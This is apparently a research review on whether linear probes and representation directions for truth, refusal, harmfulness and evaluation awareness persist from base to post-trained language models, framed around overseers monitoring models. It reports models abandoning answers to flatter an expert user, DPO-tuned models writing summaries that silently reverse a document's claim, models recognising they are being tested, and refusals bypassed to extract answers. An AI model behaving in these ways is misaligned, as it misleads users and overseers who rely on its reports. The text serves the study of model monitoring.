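which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes certain that the statements are true. Llama's instruct model had effects between 0.62 and 0.88 with its own direction and between 0.66 and 0.90 with the base model's. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same dataset, and on Mistral by no more than 0.02. So the direction that separated true from false statements in the base model could still change the instruct model's answers.

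These results exclude the SFT version of Mistral, which the researchers dropped from the probe experiments because its performance was no better than guessing. It may simply be a bad checkpoint. In the causal tracing, it gave TRUE an average probability of 78% for one set of false statements, and its map for that dataset had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's. Still, it was one of only four post-trained models, and the paper does not investigate whether its truth direction had moved or disappeared.

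### Refusal is different

The same kind of subtraction, applied to harmful and harmless requests, gives a direction associated with refusing, but the base model's direction had little in common with those of its post-trained versions. Adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse all 100 ordinary requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8% of them. The base direction had more effect on the SFT version, which refused 85%. Du and colleagues found limited transfer in a small Qwen model and a Gemma model too.

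A likely reason is that the base model had little refusal behaviour to find a direction for. It refused only about a fifth of harmful requests, and its own direction made it refuse just 59% of ordinary ones. Representing whether a sentence is true is useful in many ways during pretraining, but systematic refusal comes mainly from post-training.

Information about whether a request is harmful seems to persist much better than the refusal direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one). The frozen probes were applied to each model's instruct version and to a distilled version, which its developer had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples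 produced with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the fine-tuned versions. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Probes for the content of refused answers also often transfer from base to instruct models.

AUROC does not measure how well a probe's default cut-off works. On the base models, the probes at this cut-off wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from the other sources. On the distilled models, they wrongly flagged 38% to 68%. The probes still ranked prompts well on the distilled models, but the cut-off needed adjusting.

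### Why a probe can survive a rotation

In Tsatsos's models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees after fine-tuning. The angle did not predict how well the frozen probe performed. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

If the two classes formed round clusters of equal size and the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between them, or 87% for a rotation of 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%, which was more than cos θ in all four families. A probe's score w·h + b depends only on the component of h along w, so changes perpendicular to w don't affect it.

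A related point is that hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, take this into account by weighting the angle between two probes a and b by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose the data have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The probes a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Their cosine weighted by the data's covariance is 100 / (10 × 10.05), or 0.995, and they will rank almost every example the same way. When Ying and colleagues applied probes for one kind of truth to another kind within a 70B Llama model, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. They did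 not compare versions of a model, but the same reasoning applies. A low cosine between base and post-trained directions is therefore weak evidence that a probe trained on one version will fail on the other, and it is better to test the probe directly.

Fine-tuning changes the weights very little, which may partly explain the persistence. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to detect whether an answer agreed with a given text or image. They compared the probes' accuracies head by head between language models and their descendants that also handle images. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.98 with similar test data and 0.51 to 0.64 with different data, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between unrelated families. The average difference in attention-head weights was also about 30 times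 smaller within a family than between families. Since every model got its own probes, these results show that the same heads remained informative, but not that a probe trained on one model would work unchanged on its descendant.

### Negation and the position of the probe

The six datasets in Du and colleagues' probe-transfer test all consist of short, uncontested statements. None consists of negated statements, on which probes trained on affirmative statements often fail.

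Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" on six base models and their post-trained versions. A refitted probe at the end of the prompt separated true from false almost perfectly in both versions of every model. On a more varied set of facts, the probes' AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95 in the base models and 0.88 to 0.94 in the final post-trained versions. Truth was therefore about as recoverable after post-training as before, provided the experimenter trained a new probe.

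However, the meaning of the plain-statement direction changed. The table gives AUROC on the negated statements, converted from Laubrock's d′ values, for two models before and after SFT.

| | OLMo 2 7B, base | After SFT | Apertus 1.5 8B, base | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on plain statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

In both base models, the plain-statement probe ranked the negated statements backwards. After SFT, a probe trained the same way ranked them mostly or almost entirely correctly. A refitted probe found the information in the base models, but the models used it poorly in their answers. Fine-tuning brought this latent knowledge into the models' answers and improved them, without adding anything that the probe could detect.

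Post-training does not always have this effect. When Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes could still tell the texts apart.

Whether a frozen probe still works also depends on the token and layer it reads. On the tokens of the German texts, base probes transferred to the final models with almost no loss, though many were so close to perfect that only the short chat messages gave a real test. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew with depth. For judgements of truth and of whether hotel reviews were genuine, it averaged 0.5 to 1.1 units of d′ in the upper third of the layers, except that OLMo 2 showed no loss on negated statements. A loss of that size would lower a probe's AUROC from 0.92 to between 0.86 and 0.74. Refitted probes recovered much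 of this, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared. But in four of the six model families, post-training made even refitted last-token probes worse on at least one set of the German texts.

Du and colleagues read a middle layer at the end of a short statement, which may be about the most favourable place for a frozen probe. It is unclear which prompts they used to compute the truth direction. According to the main text, four labelled examples came before each statement, but according to the appendix, the statements were bare and the examples were added only for steering. The prompt can matter as much as the training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction in the early and middle layers almost perpendicular to the one for the bare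 statement.

Laubrock's experiments also complicate the finding that a base model often cannot use states from its post-trained version. He copied the states of all tokens in the negated statement at once from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model. At layer 12, this transferred 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, the same method transferred at most 23%, but copying the states of the tokens after the statement transferred nearly all of the improvement by layer 10. The upper layers of both base models could therefore use the new states. Du and colleagues replaced one state at a time, which may be too little if the information is spread over several tokens.

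### Statements that are harder still

Some kinds of statements may have no general truth direction for post-training to preserve. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country, and had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model did represent some information about whether those statements were true. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations likewise stayed below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The paper covers only instruct models, so it is unknown whether the base versions differ.

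Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models on a harder case, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a made-up biography of an expert user who stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie, though it may not always be one, since a model could treat an expert's opinion as evidence. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected these switches with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 8B and 70B base Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe trained on all kinds of truth and lying together still did well on the 70B chat model, so the information was present but less aligned with how the model represents ordinary truth. The researchers trained separate probes for each model, so they tested how the kinds of truth relate to each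 other within a model and did not test whether a probe trained on a base model still works on its chat version.

Longer training can reduce frozen probes to near-chance performance, as happened within 1,500 further steps in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026). The researchers ran the same inputs through the earlier and later models and fitted an affine map, h′ = Ah + b, between the two sets of hidden states. This required no labels and restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. An overseer who still has the old model could try this before collecting new labels, but it can only help if the later model still holds the information and represents it differently. In other runs, with a different training objective, refitted probes also failed.

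None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference tuning. Llama's instruct model went through both SFT and RLHF, and Du and colleagues had no checkpoint from between the two. Their SFT version of Llama isn't an earlier stage of the instruct model, because a different group trained it from the same base model on its own data. The distilled models in Tsatsos's study had no preference tuning. An experimenter needs checkpoints saved along a single training run to separate the effects of the stages.

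## Open models followed through each stage of training

Most developers who release weights publish only a base model and a finished one. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also publishes the versions in between. It has released checkpoints of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 from after SFT, after DPO and after the final round of reinforcement learning. It has done the same for Tülu 3, a post-training recipe it applied to Meta's Llama 3.1. Researchers can compare the SFT and DPO checkpoints to see what changed during preference tuning, which they can't do with only a base model and its instruct version.

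These comparisons are observational. The DPO stage differs from the SFT stage in its data as well as its objective, and it always comes second. A change at DPO could therefore come from the new prompts rather than from learning which of two answers people prefer. To isolate the objective, an experimenter would have to train two copies of the SFT checkpoint on the same pairs of answers, one with DPO and one by imitating the preferred answers. OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 also share post-training data, so the models are not fully independent.

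### Before post-training starts

Pretraining changes probe results more than any later stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes for truth to checkpoints of OLMo-3, using a million labels for each checkpoint. The table gives probe error.

| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
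| End of the second stage | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Early in its training, the 32B model had a higher error than the finished 7B model, so longer training can outweigh a more than fourfold difference in size. The second stage of the 7B model's pretraining had about 3% as many steps as the first but removed almost a third of the remaining error, so the number of steps alone doesn't reliably predict how well truth can be read from a model.

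A falling error on factual statements could mean that the model has learned more facts or that it represents them more readably. The binding task that Ravulapalli and Chadha gave to Pythia avoids this ambiguity, because the prompt itself pairs each name with a task and the model doesn't need to have stored anything. In a second implementation of the experiment on Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972 over pretraining, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610. On the questions that the final model got wrong, the probe still named the right task 95.3% of the time, against 16.7% for a random choice among the six tasks in the prompt. (The first implementation, with a fixed middle layer, had given probe accuracies of at most 0.71, so a lot depends on the set-up.)

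The researchers also tried to fix wrong answers by pushing the hidden state towards the answer the probe gave. For comparison, they pushed it towards the known correct answer. The table shows how many wrong answers each method fixed.

| Model | Step | Wrong answers | Push towards the probe's answer | Push towards the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 |
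| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 35 | 98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 100 | 159 |

At step 8,000, the later layers of the 1.4B model could already turn a suitably altered state into the right answer. Probe-guided repairs probably improved because the probe picked the right target more often, although the researchers didn't record the data that would confirm this. In the 6.9B model, both methods improved a lot, so its later layers may also have changed.

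### Truth probes after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Wu and Wei fitted the same kind of probe to the three post-trained checkpoints of each OLMo-3 model. The final checkpoint is Instruct for the 7B model and Think, a reasoning model, for the 32B model.

| Model | Labels | Error, base | Error, three post-trained checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
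| 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

Post-training lowered the error at every number of labels. With a million labels, the errors of each model's three post-trained checkpoints were within 0.002 of one another, so the gain came from SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning had no noticeable further effect. With 1,000 labels, DPO lowered the 7B model's error further, from 0.16 to 0.14, but did not lower the 32B model's error.

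Wu and Wei compared the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, though no checkpoints between the two versions are public. With 100,000 labels, probes of the Instruct models had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of probes of the base models. They also needed far fewer labels. According to the fitted curves, a probe of the 7B model covers half the distance to its lowest error with about 106 labels for the base version and about 6 for the Instruct version. The figure of 6 is an extrapolation, since the smallest training set had 32 labels. Two later models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, showed no gain. Their error was about 0.005 higher than the size law for Qwen3.5 base models predicts, but Wu and Wei had no base model of that size for a direct comparison.

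The way Wu and Wei presented the statements may favor post-trained models. They formatted each statement as a user's message in a chat, followed by the markers that open the assistant's turn, and applied the probe to the hidden state at the last marker. Post-training teaches a model to begin its answers at that point, so the hidden state there may summarize whatever matters about the message, including whether it is true. A base model's training does less to encourage this. Some of the gain could therefore come from information moving to the token that the probe reads.

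The figures are compatible with post-training mainly making truth more prominent at that token, since it removed a quarter to a third of the error with 1,000 labels but only about 14% with a million. Laubrock's refitted probes, by contrast, recovered truth about equally well before and after post-training. Testing the models on bare statements would help settle the matter, as would running the all-layer probe on post-trained models. That probe reads every token, but Wu and Wei used it only on base models.

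All three post-trained checkpoints had learned to answer in the chat format, so the format can't easily explain why the error stays level from SFT onwards. That finding matters most for preference tuning, and it is therefore more secure than the comparison with the base model.

### Bindings in OLMo-2, and reinforcement learning on code

Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar pattern when they gave the binding task to OLMo-2-7B. The base model got 194 of 400 questions wrong. That number fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off.

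SFT seems to have improved the model's representation about as much as its output, removing 78% of the probe's errors and 70% of the model's. The output improved by 34 percentage points and the probe by less than 17, but the probe had less room to improve, so this difference doesn't show that SFT mainly taught the model to state what it already represented. The model's ranking of the possible answers also agreed more closely with the probe's after SFT (the rank correlation rose from 0.367 to 0.667). All of these results come from one model, and the raw data are not yet public.

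Reinforcement learning had a different effect in a separate run, in which the developers trained OLMo-3 7B with a reward for code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on prompts with ten pairings fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while refitted probes showed no detectable trend. Pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer recovered part of the lost accuracy. The training seems to have damaged the model's output without degrading the information in its hidden state.

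However, the same paper's comparison of frozen and refitted probes is a reason to doubt that reading. Even the refitted probes lost 0.072 in accuracy (p = 0.012), nearly as much as the output did. The analysis that found no trend used only five checkpoints from the run and could easily have missed a decline of that size. Some of the binding information probably did become harder to recover.

### A direction that stays put after SFT

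Refitted probes cannot show whether a representation has moved. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the directions themselves. They used 16 pairs of short prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' hidden states at the last token to get a direction, and checked whether it separated real conversations from benchmark questions.

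The separation appeared at some layers of the base OLMo-3 models, improved at SFT and then stayed about the same. The directions from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees apart). Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 (44 degrees) at 7B and 0.83 (34 degrees) at 32B, so almost all of the rotation happened at SFT. A probe trained on the base model might still work after such a rotation, as the frozen probes in Tsatsos's study did after rotations of up to 35 degrees.

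Heidari and colleagues also had another model judge whether the checkpoints' answers showed any sign of recognising a test. The table gives the percentage of 3,000 answers that did.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

At 32B the percentage nearly doubled between SFT and the final model, although the direction hardly changed. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous, so the table alone provides little evidence, but the steering results are more informative. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards the evaluation side, the models mentioned being tested more often. This effect grew with each training stage and became concentrated in fewer layers. DPO and reinforcement learning thus increased how strongly the direction could influence the output, but hardly changed the direction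 itself.

It is less clear that the models use this direction without steering. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer mentioned a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than that of a random direction.

### The same information with the opposite effect

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) shows that a model's output can change while a probe for the relevant information stays almost perfect. The researchers asked OLMo-2 32B whether claims posted on social media were true. They included a short profile of the poster and varied only the job, for example from line cook to vice-president of a logistics company. The base model was slightly less likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, but after post-training it was slightly more likely to. The total change was less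 than one percentage point but statistically reliable, and it recurred on 400 new claims after the researchers had set their predictions in advance.

Linear probes identified the poster's job with about 100% accuracy at every stage of training. This is expected because the prompt states the job, and accuracy that high leaves no room to detect an improvement. A better test is to measure how the vector from higher-status to lower-status jobs changes. It did not grow longer with training, and in the deep layers its cosine similarity with the base model's vector stayed between 0.69 and 0.76.

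The effect of pushing the hidden state along that direction reversed during post-training. The researchers measured effects on a probit scale, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points for answers near 50%. A push towards the lower-status side changed the answer by −0.009 in the base model (towards "true"), +0.005 after SFT, +0.009 after DPO and +0.011 in the final model (towards "false"). About 70% of the shift happened at SFT, and the later stages added the rest. The pushes were about as large as the differences the jobs themselves produced, which suggests that the model does use this direction.

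AlDahoul and Zaki traced the reversal to a change in how the lower-status direction related to the direction for "false". In the deep layers of the base model, the two pointed partly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.24, but from SFT onwards they no longer did. It is hard to say whether that counts as a change in the representation or in the readout. Separate probes for the job and for truth could both keep working without showing an overseer why the model's verdicts had changed.

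The effect also depends on the post-training recipe. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct start from the same base model, but the bias against lower-status posters increased only in Tülu 3. The increase was 0.012 after SFT, 0.016 after DPO and 0.021 at the end of training. The finding that SFT caused the increase in OLMo-2 therefore does not apply to SFT in general.

### Effective rank is not recoverability

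One study has tracked the overall shape of the hidden states through post-training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many directions the states effectively occupy. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

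RankMe is 10 when variance is spread evenly over ten directions, and 1.38 when one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%. In Tülu 3.1, an 8B model based on Llama, RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

RankMe doesn't measure how much information the hidden states contain, so changes in it don't show that preference tuning adds information or that reinforcement learning removes it. Multiplying one coordinate of every hidden state by ten changes RankMe, but a linear probe refitted without regularisation can divide the matching weight by ten and make the same predictions as before. With regularisation and few labels, directions with little variance become harder to use, so RankMe may be somewhat related to how many labels a probe needs.

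Other results from Li and colleagues also count against reading RankMe as a measure of knowledge. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the SciQ science questions stayed at 97.0% when they removed the 50 directions with the most variance, but fell to 30.8% when they kept only those 50. Most of what the model needed to answer the questions was therefore available in directions that contribute little to total variance. In Pythia, most of the improvement on the factual questions of TriviaQA came during a phase of pretraining when RankMe was falling.

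Reinforcement learning did reduce the variety of the answers. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO checkpoint when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. The model may still have represented the rarer solutions but no longer produced them, or it may have lost them. Counting correct answers can't show which happened.

### Probing for preferences

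If preference tuning changes any of a model's representations, it is most likely to change the representation of what people prefer. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, on pretrained models and on the same models after SFT and preference tuning. The table gives the probes' accuracy before and after this tuning, in per cent.

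| Model | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 57.7 | 77.7 → 79.4 | 62.6 → 62.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 61.0 | 79.0 → 80.4 | 60.2 → 62.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 → 59.4 | 75.3 → 76.3 | 62.1 → 60.0 |

Scores rose by 0.6 points on average, and none changed by more than 2.1. Given the confidence intervals, there may have been no change. The low scores on HH-RLHF are due more to the data, since people agree with one another only about 63% of the time on those pairs.

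Whether a model's output reflected these preferences depended on its size. Instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B chose the preferred answer in Nectar 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing, although a probe trained on 500 labels scored at least 75%. Gemma 3 4B chose correctly 85.0% of the time and was more accurate than its own probe.

The paper also reports a case in which preference tuning seems to erase information. PRISM is a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the average states for preferred and rejected PRISM answers were clearly separate, but in the tuned version they were much closer together. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that tuning on mainstream preferences erased the distinction. However, their evidence for the tuned model is a plot of the averages, with no probe accuracy, and the two groups of answers could remain just as separable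 if the spread around each average also shrank. This is still the best hint so far of damage from preference tuning, and it would be easy to check with refitted probes.

### Where DPO does the most damage

The output of these models shows a different pattern. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested them on summarising 940 documents, each of which presents its main claim as the finding of a large study. Each document has two versions that differ only in the claim, which agrees with what the model would normally say in one version and conflicts with it in the other. A faithful summary reports the claim in both cases, with any disclaimer kept clearly separate. The table shows the drop in faithful summaries, in percentage points, when the claim conflicted with what the model would normally say.

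| Model | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | – |

DPO increased the gap to between two and seven times its previous size. Reinforcement learning reduced it slightly in the 8B Tülu model but not in the 70B one. The models could still summarise, since nearly all their summaries were faithful when they agreed with the claim.

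On safety-related documents with conflicting claims, 90.9% of the summaries by Tülu 3 70B were faithful after SFT and 36.3% after DPO. Summaries that weakened the claim rose from 2.3% to 4.9%, while those that stated its opposite, with no sign of the change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. These reversals matter for overseers because someone who read only the summary would believe the opposite of what the document said.

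Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalised faithful summaries of harmful or false claims, and that the models generalised from these examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a controlled training run without any safety data, SFT still produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5.

The information missing from these summaries is probably still in the model. A model has to process a claim to state its opposite so reliably, and the injectivity theorem implies that the document's wording still affects the hidden state. But Zahraei and colleagues measured only outputs, so nobody has shown that a probe could recover the claim while the model misreports it.

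### Readout or representation?

These studies make it plausible that preference tuning changes how a model turns its representations into output more than it changes the representations themselves. In OLMo-3, DPO left truth about as easy to read as before and barely moved the direction for evaluation awareness, but it more than doubled the 7B model's faithfulness gap. Steering effects also kept growing after the directions had settled.

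The weak point of this argument is that it compares probes and outputs from different tasks. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured both on one task, but DPO changed neither very much there. DPO clearly changed the output in the summaries, but that task had no probe. A truth probe trained on short factual statements may miss whatever DPO changes when a model summarises a document it disagrees with. In the fact-checking results, a slight change in the angle between two directions was also associated with a reversal in the output that neither probe would have detected. The results also do not extend to reinforcement learning in general. The run on code degraded both frozen and refitted probes, and rewards that train a model to bluff could do more damage.

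The Tülu 3 checkpoints would allow a direct test. An experimenter could train a probe on the SFT model's hidden state just before the summary states the claim, to predict which version of the claim the document contains, and then apply the frozen probe to the DPO model. The probe would have to work on topics absent from its training data, so that it couldn't rely on particular words. If it still worked on the summaries that reverse the claim, DPO would have hidden the information, and if only a refitted probe worked, DPO would have moved it. The experimenter should also compare the probabilities that the DPO model gives to the faithful and reversed sentences. If the faithful sentence is only slightly less probable, an overseer could detect the problem from these probabilities without a probe.

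## Information that models refuse to give

A refusal is a simpler failure than a false summary because the model declines to answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether a probe could predict the answer a chat model would have given if it had not refused.

### Predicting the missing answer

The experiments tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B on questions about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. For each group, the researchers wrote about a dozen questions with numerical answers, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the percentage with a criminal record. They obtained reference answers by getting past the models' refusals in two ways, and dropped the cases where this failed.

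The probe's input did not include the question. The model read only the neutral sentence "This document describes [entity]", and the researchers saved the hidden state h at the last token. For each layer they fitted a ridge regression, which picks the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the reference answer for entity i, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and reference answers on held-out entities, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The paper gives the score of the best layer. Choosing the best of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers by test score inflates the reported score somewhat.

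On the 9B model, correlations for occupations were mostly around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models did much worse, although many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Results were best on average for countries, where correlations for average IQ exceeded 0.8 across the models, and worst for political leaders and invented people.

On average, the models refused these questions 63% of the time, but the rate varied greatly between questions. The table gives the percentage of occupations for which each model refused to answer.

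| Question about a job | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 80 | 84 | 22 |
| Percentage with a criminal record | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Percentage who are women | 10 | 100 | 7 |
| Average yearly income | 0 | 100 | 93 |

Gemma 2 9B always answers the question about income, so a good probe for income on that model would not be evidence about refused knowledge. The low refusal rate for the percentage of women matters more, because that question is one of the paper's two main examples and Gemma 2 9B refused it only a tenth of the time.

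### From the base model to the chat model

Shrivastava and Holtzman then trained probes on the base versions of the three models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The base models had no refusal training, so the researchers asked them the questions directly and used their answers as labels. On many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the chat model's answers about as well as the chat model's own probes did. They often did badly on political leaders and invented people, though in many of those cases the chat model's own probe had done badly too.

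This test is demanding because both the hidden states and the answers can differ between the two models. If a frozen probe passes, post-training left its direction mostly usable, and the two models give similar answers. A failure could mean that the direction moved or that the chat model gives different numbers. Training the base-model probe on the chat model's answers would separate these explanations, since only the hidden states would then differ.

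Correlation is also a lenient measure, because it would not change if a frozen probe put every job's average IQ 20 points too high. An overseer who wanted the actual numbers, and not just the ranking, would need some answers from the chat model to correct the scale. Tsatsos's frozen probes for harmful requests needed a similar correction.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

To find out, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the chat models to compare entities, for example to say which of two countries has more income inequality. They again had to get past refusals. For each question they sampled 15,000 pairs, which gives each occupation about 32 comparisons. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into a ranking by giving each entity i a score sᵢ such that

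P(i chosen over j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

If one job scores 1 higher than another, the model should choose it 73% of the time. The researchers compared how these scores and the probe's predictions ranked the jobs. On Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for the average IQ and the percentage of women in each occupation. The base model's probes had also transferred best on those two questions. In the abstract, the researchers conclude that models "actively" use the information, but in the discussion they claim only preliminary confidence.

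The correlation is weak evidence that the model uses the probe's direction when it makes comparisons. The researchers trained the probe to predict the model's direct answers. If the model's comparisons agree with those answers, a probe that predicts the answers well will also correlate with the comparisons, whether or not the model uses its direction. The answers and the comparisons could both depend on some other feature, such as how prestigious a job is. Reporting the best layer for each question raises the correlations further.

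Steering one job's hidden state along the probe's direction would be a causal test. The result is hard to predict, because steering did almost nothing in Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma even though the probe was perfect. The test would also need a task that the model performs without refusing. Shrivastava and Holtzman worry that a model might recommend a less demanding course of study to someone whose job it associates with low intelligence, but they did not test this.

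### What the model would say, and what is true

The labels are the model's own answers, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer. Nobody knows the average IQ of people in each of 939 occupations, and an invented person has no height or income. Shrivastava and Holtzman say explicitly that they endorse none of these figures and want to know only whether a model will reveal them. Their results therefore concern latent associations, many of them stereotypes, more than latent facts. These associations may be what an overseer needs to check a model for bias, but learning about the world would require a different experiment. Some of the questions, such as those on population and infant mortality, have published answers, so it would be easy to compare the probe's predictions with real figures.

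The model may also make up an answer. When the researchers trained probes on hidden states from the prompts that got past the refusals, correlations rose by more than 0.1 on nearly every question with one of their two methods. With the other, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They acknowledge that the models may be making up answers, but they call the improvement surprisingly small and lean towards the view that the models draw on stored associations. Some improvement is expected anyway, because those prompts mention the attribute and the neutral sentence does not.

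The comparisons are better evidence that the model isn't inventing its numbers than that it uses them, because numbers invented at random would not match the choices a model makes when asked in a different way. But a model can also invent answers systematically. If it has no stored figure for the average IQ of a profession, it may derive one from the words usually found near that profession's name. Its answers would then be consistent and predictable from the hidden state, even though it held no estimate before someone asked.

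### What word associations can explain

Static word vectors, a technique older than transformers, give each word one fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words appear near it in a large body of text. These patterns carry a surprising amount of information. The vector for "nurse" is the same in every sentence, and the technique does no computation over the sentence as a whole.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used such vectors to re-examine four well-known probing results, on places, dates, pain and emotions. The table shows the results for places and for historical figures' years of death. R² is the share of variation that a linear probe explains on held-out names, and all rows use the same names.

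| Representation of the name | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec vector for the particular place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B hidden states | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B hidden states | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

The language models did better than averaged word vectors, but much of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country, even Llama-2-7B ordered places poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on a slightly larger set of names. The vectors for particular places and people closed most of the remaining gap. The comparison somewhat favored these vectors, because Barenholtz supplied each entity's identity, which a language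 model has to work out from the name, and because the vectors came from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

Barenholtz did not test IQ, crime or the other attributes in the refusal study, but older research covers some similar ones. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted facts about countries from static vectors of their names. Their predictions of a country's rank in fertility were typically off by 12% of the length of the list, versus 24% for always guessing the average. The refusal study also asked about population and life expectancy. The errors were 25% versus 42% for population and 20% versus 24% for life expectancy, so the vectors helped only slightly with life expectancy.

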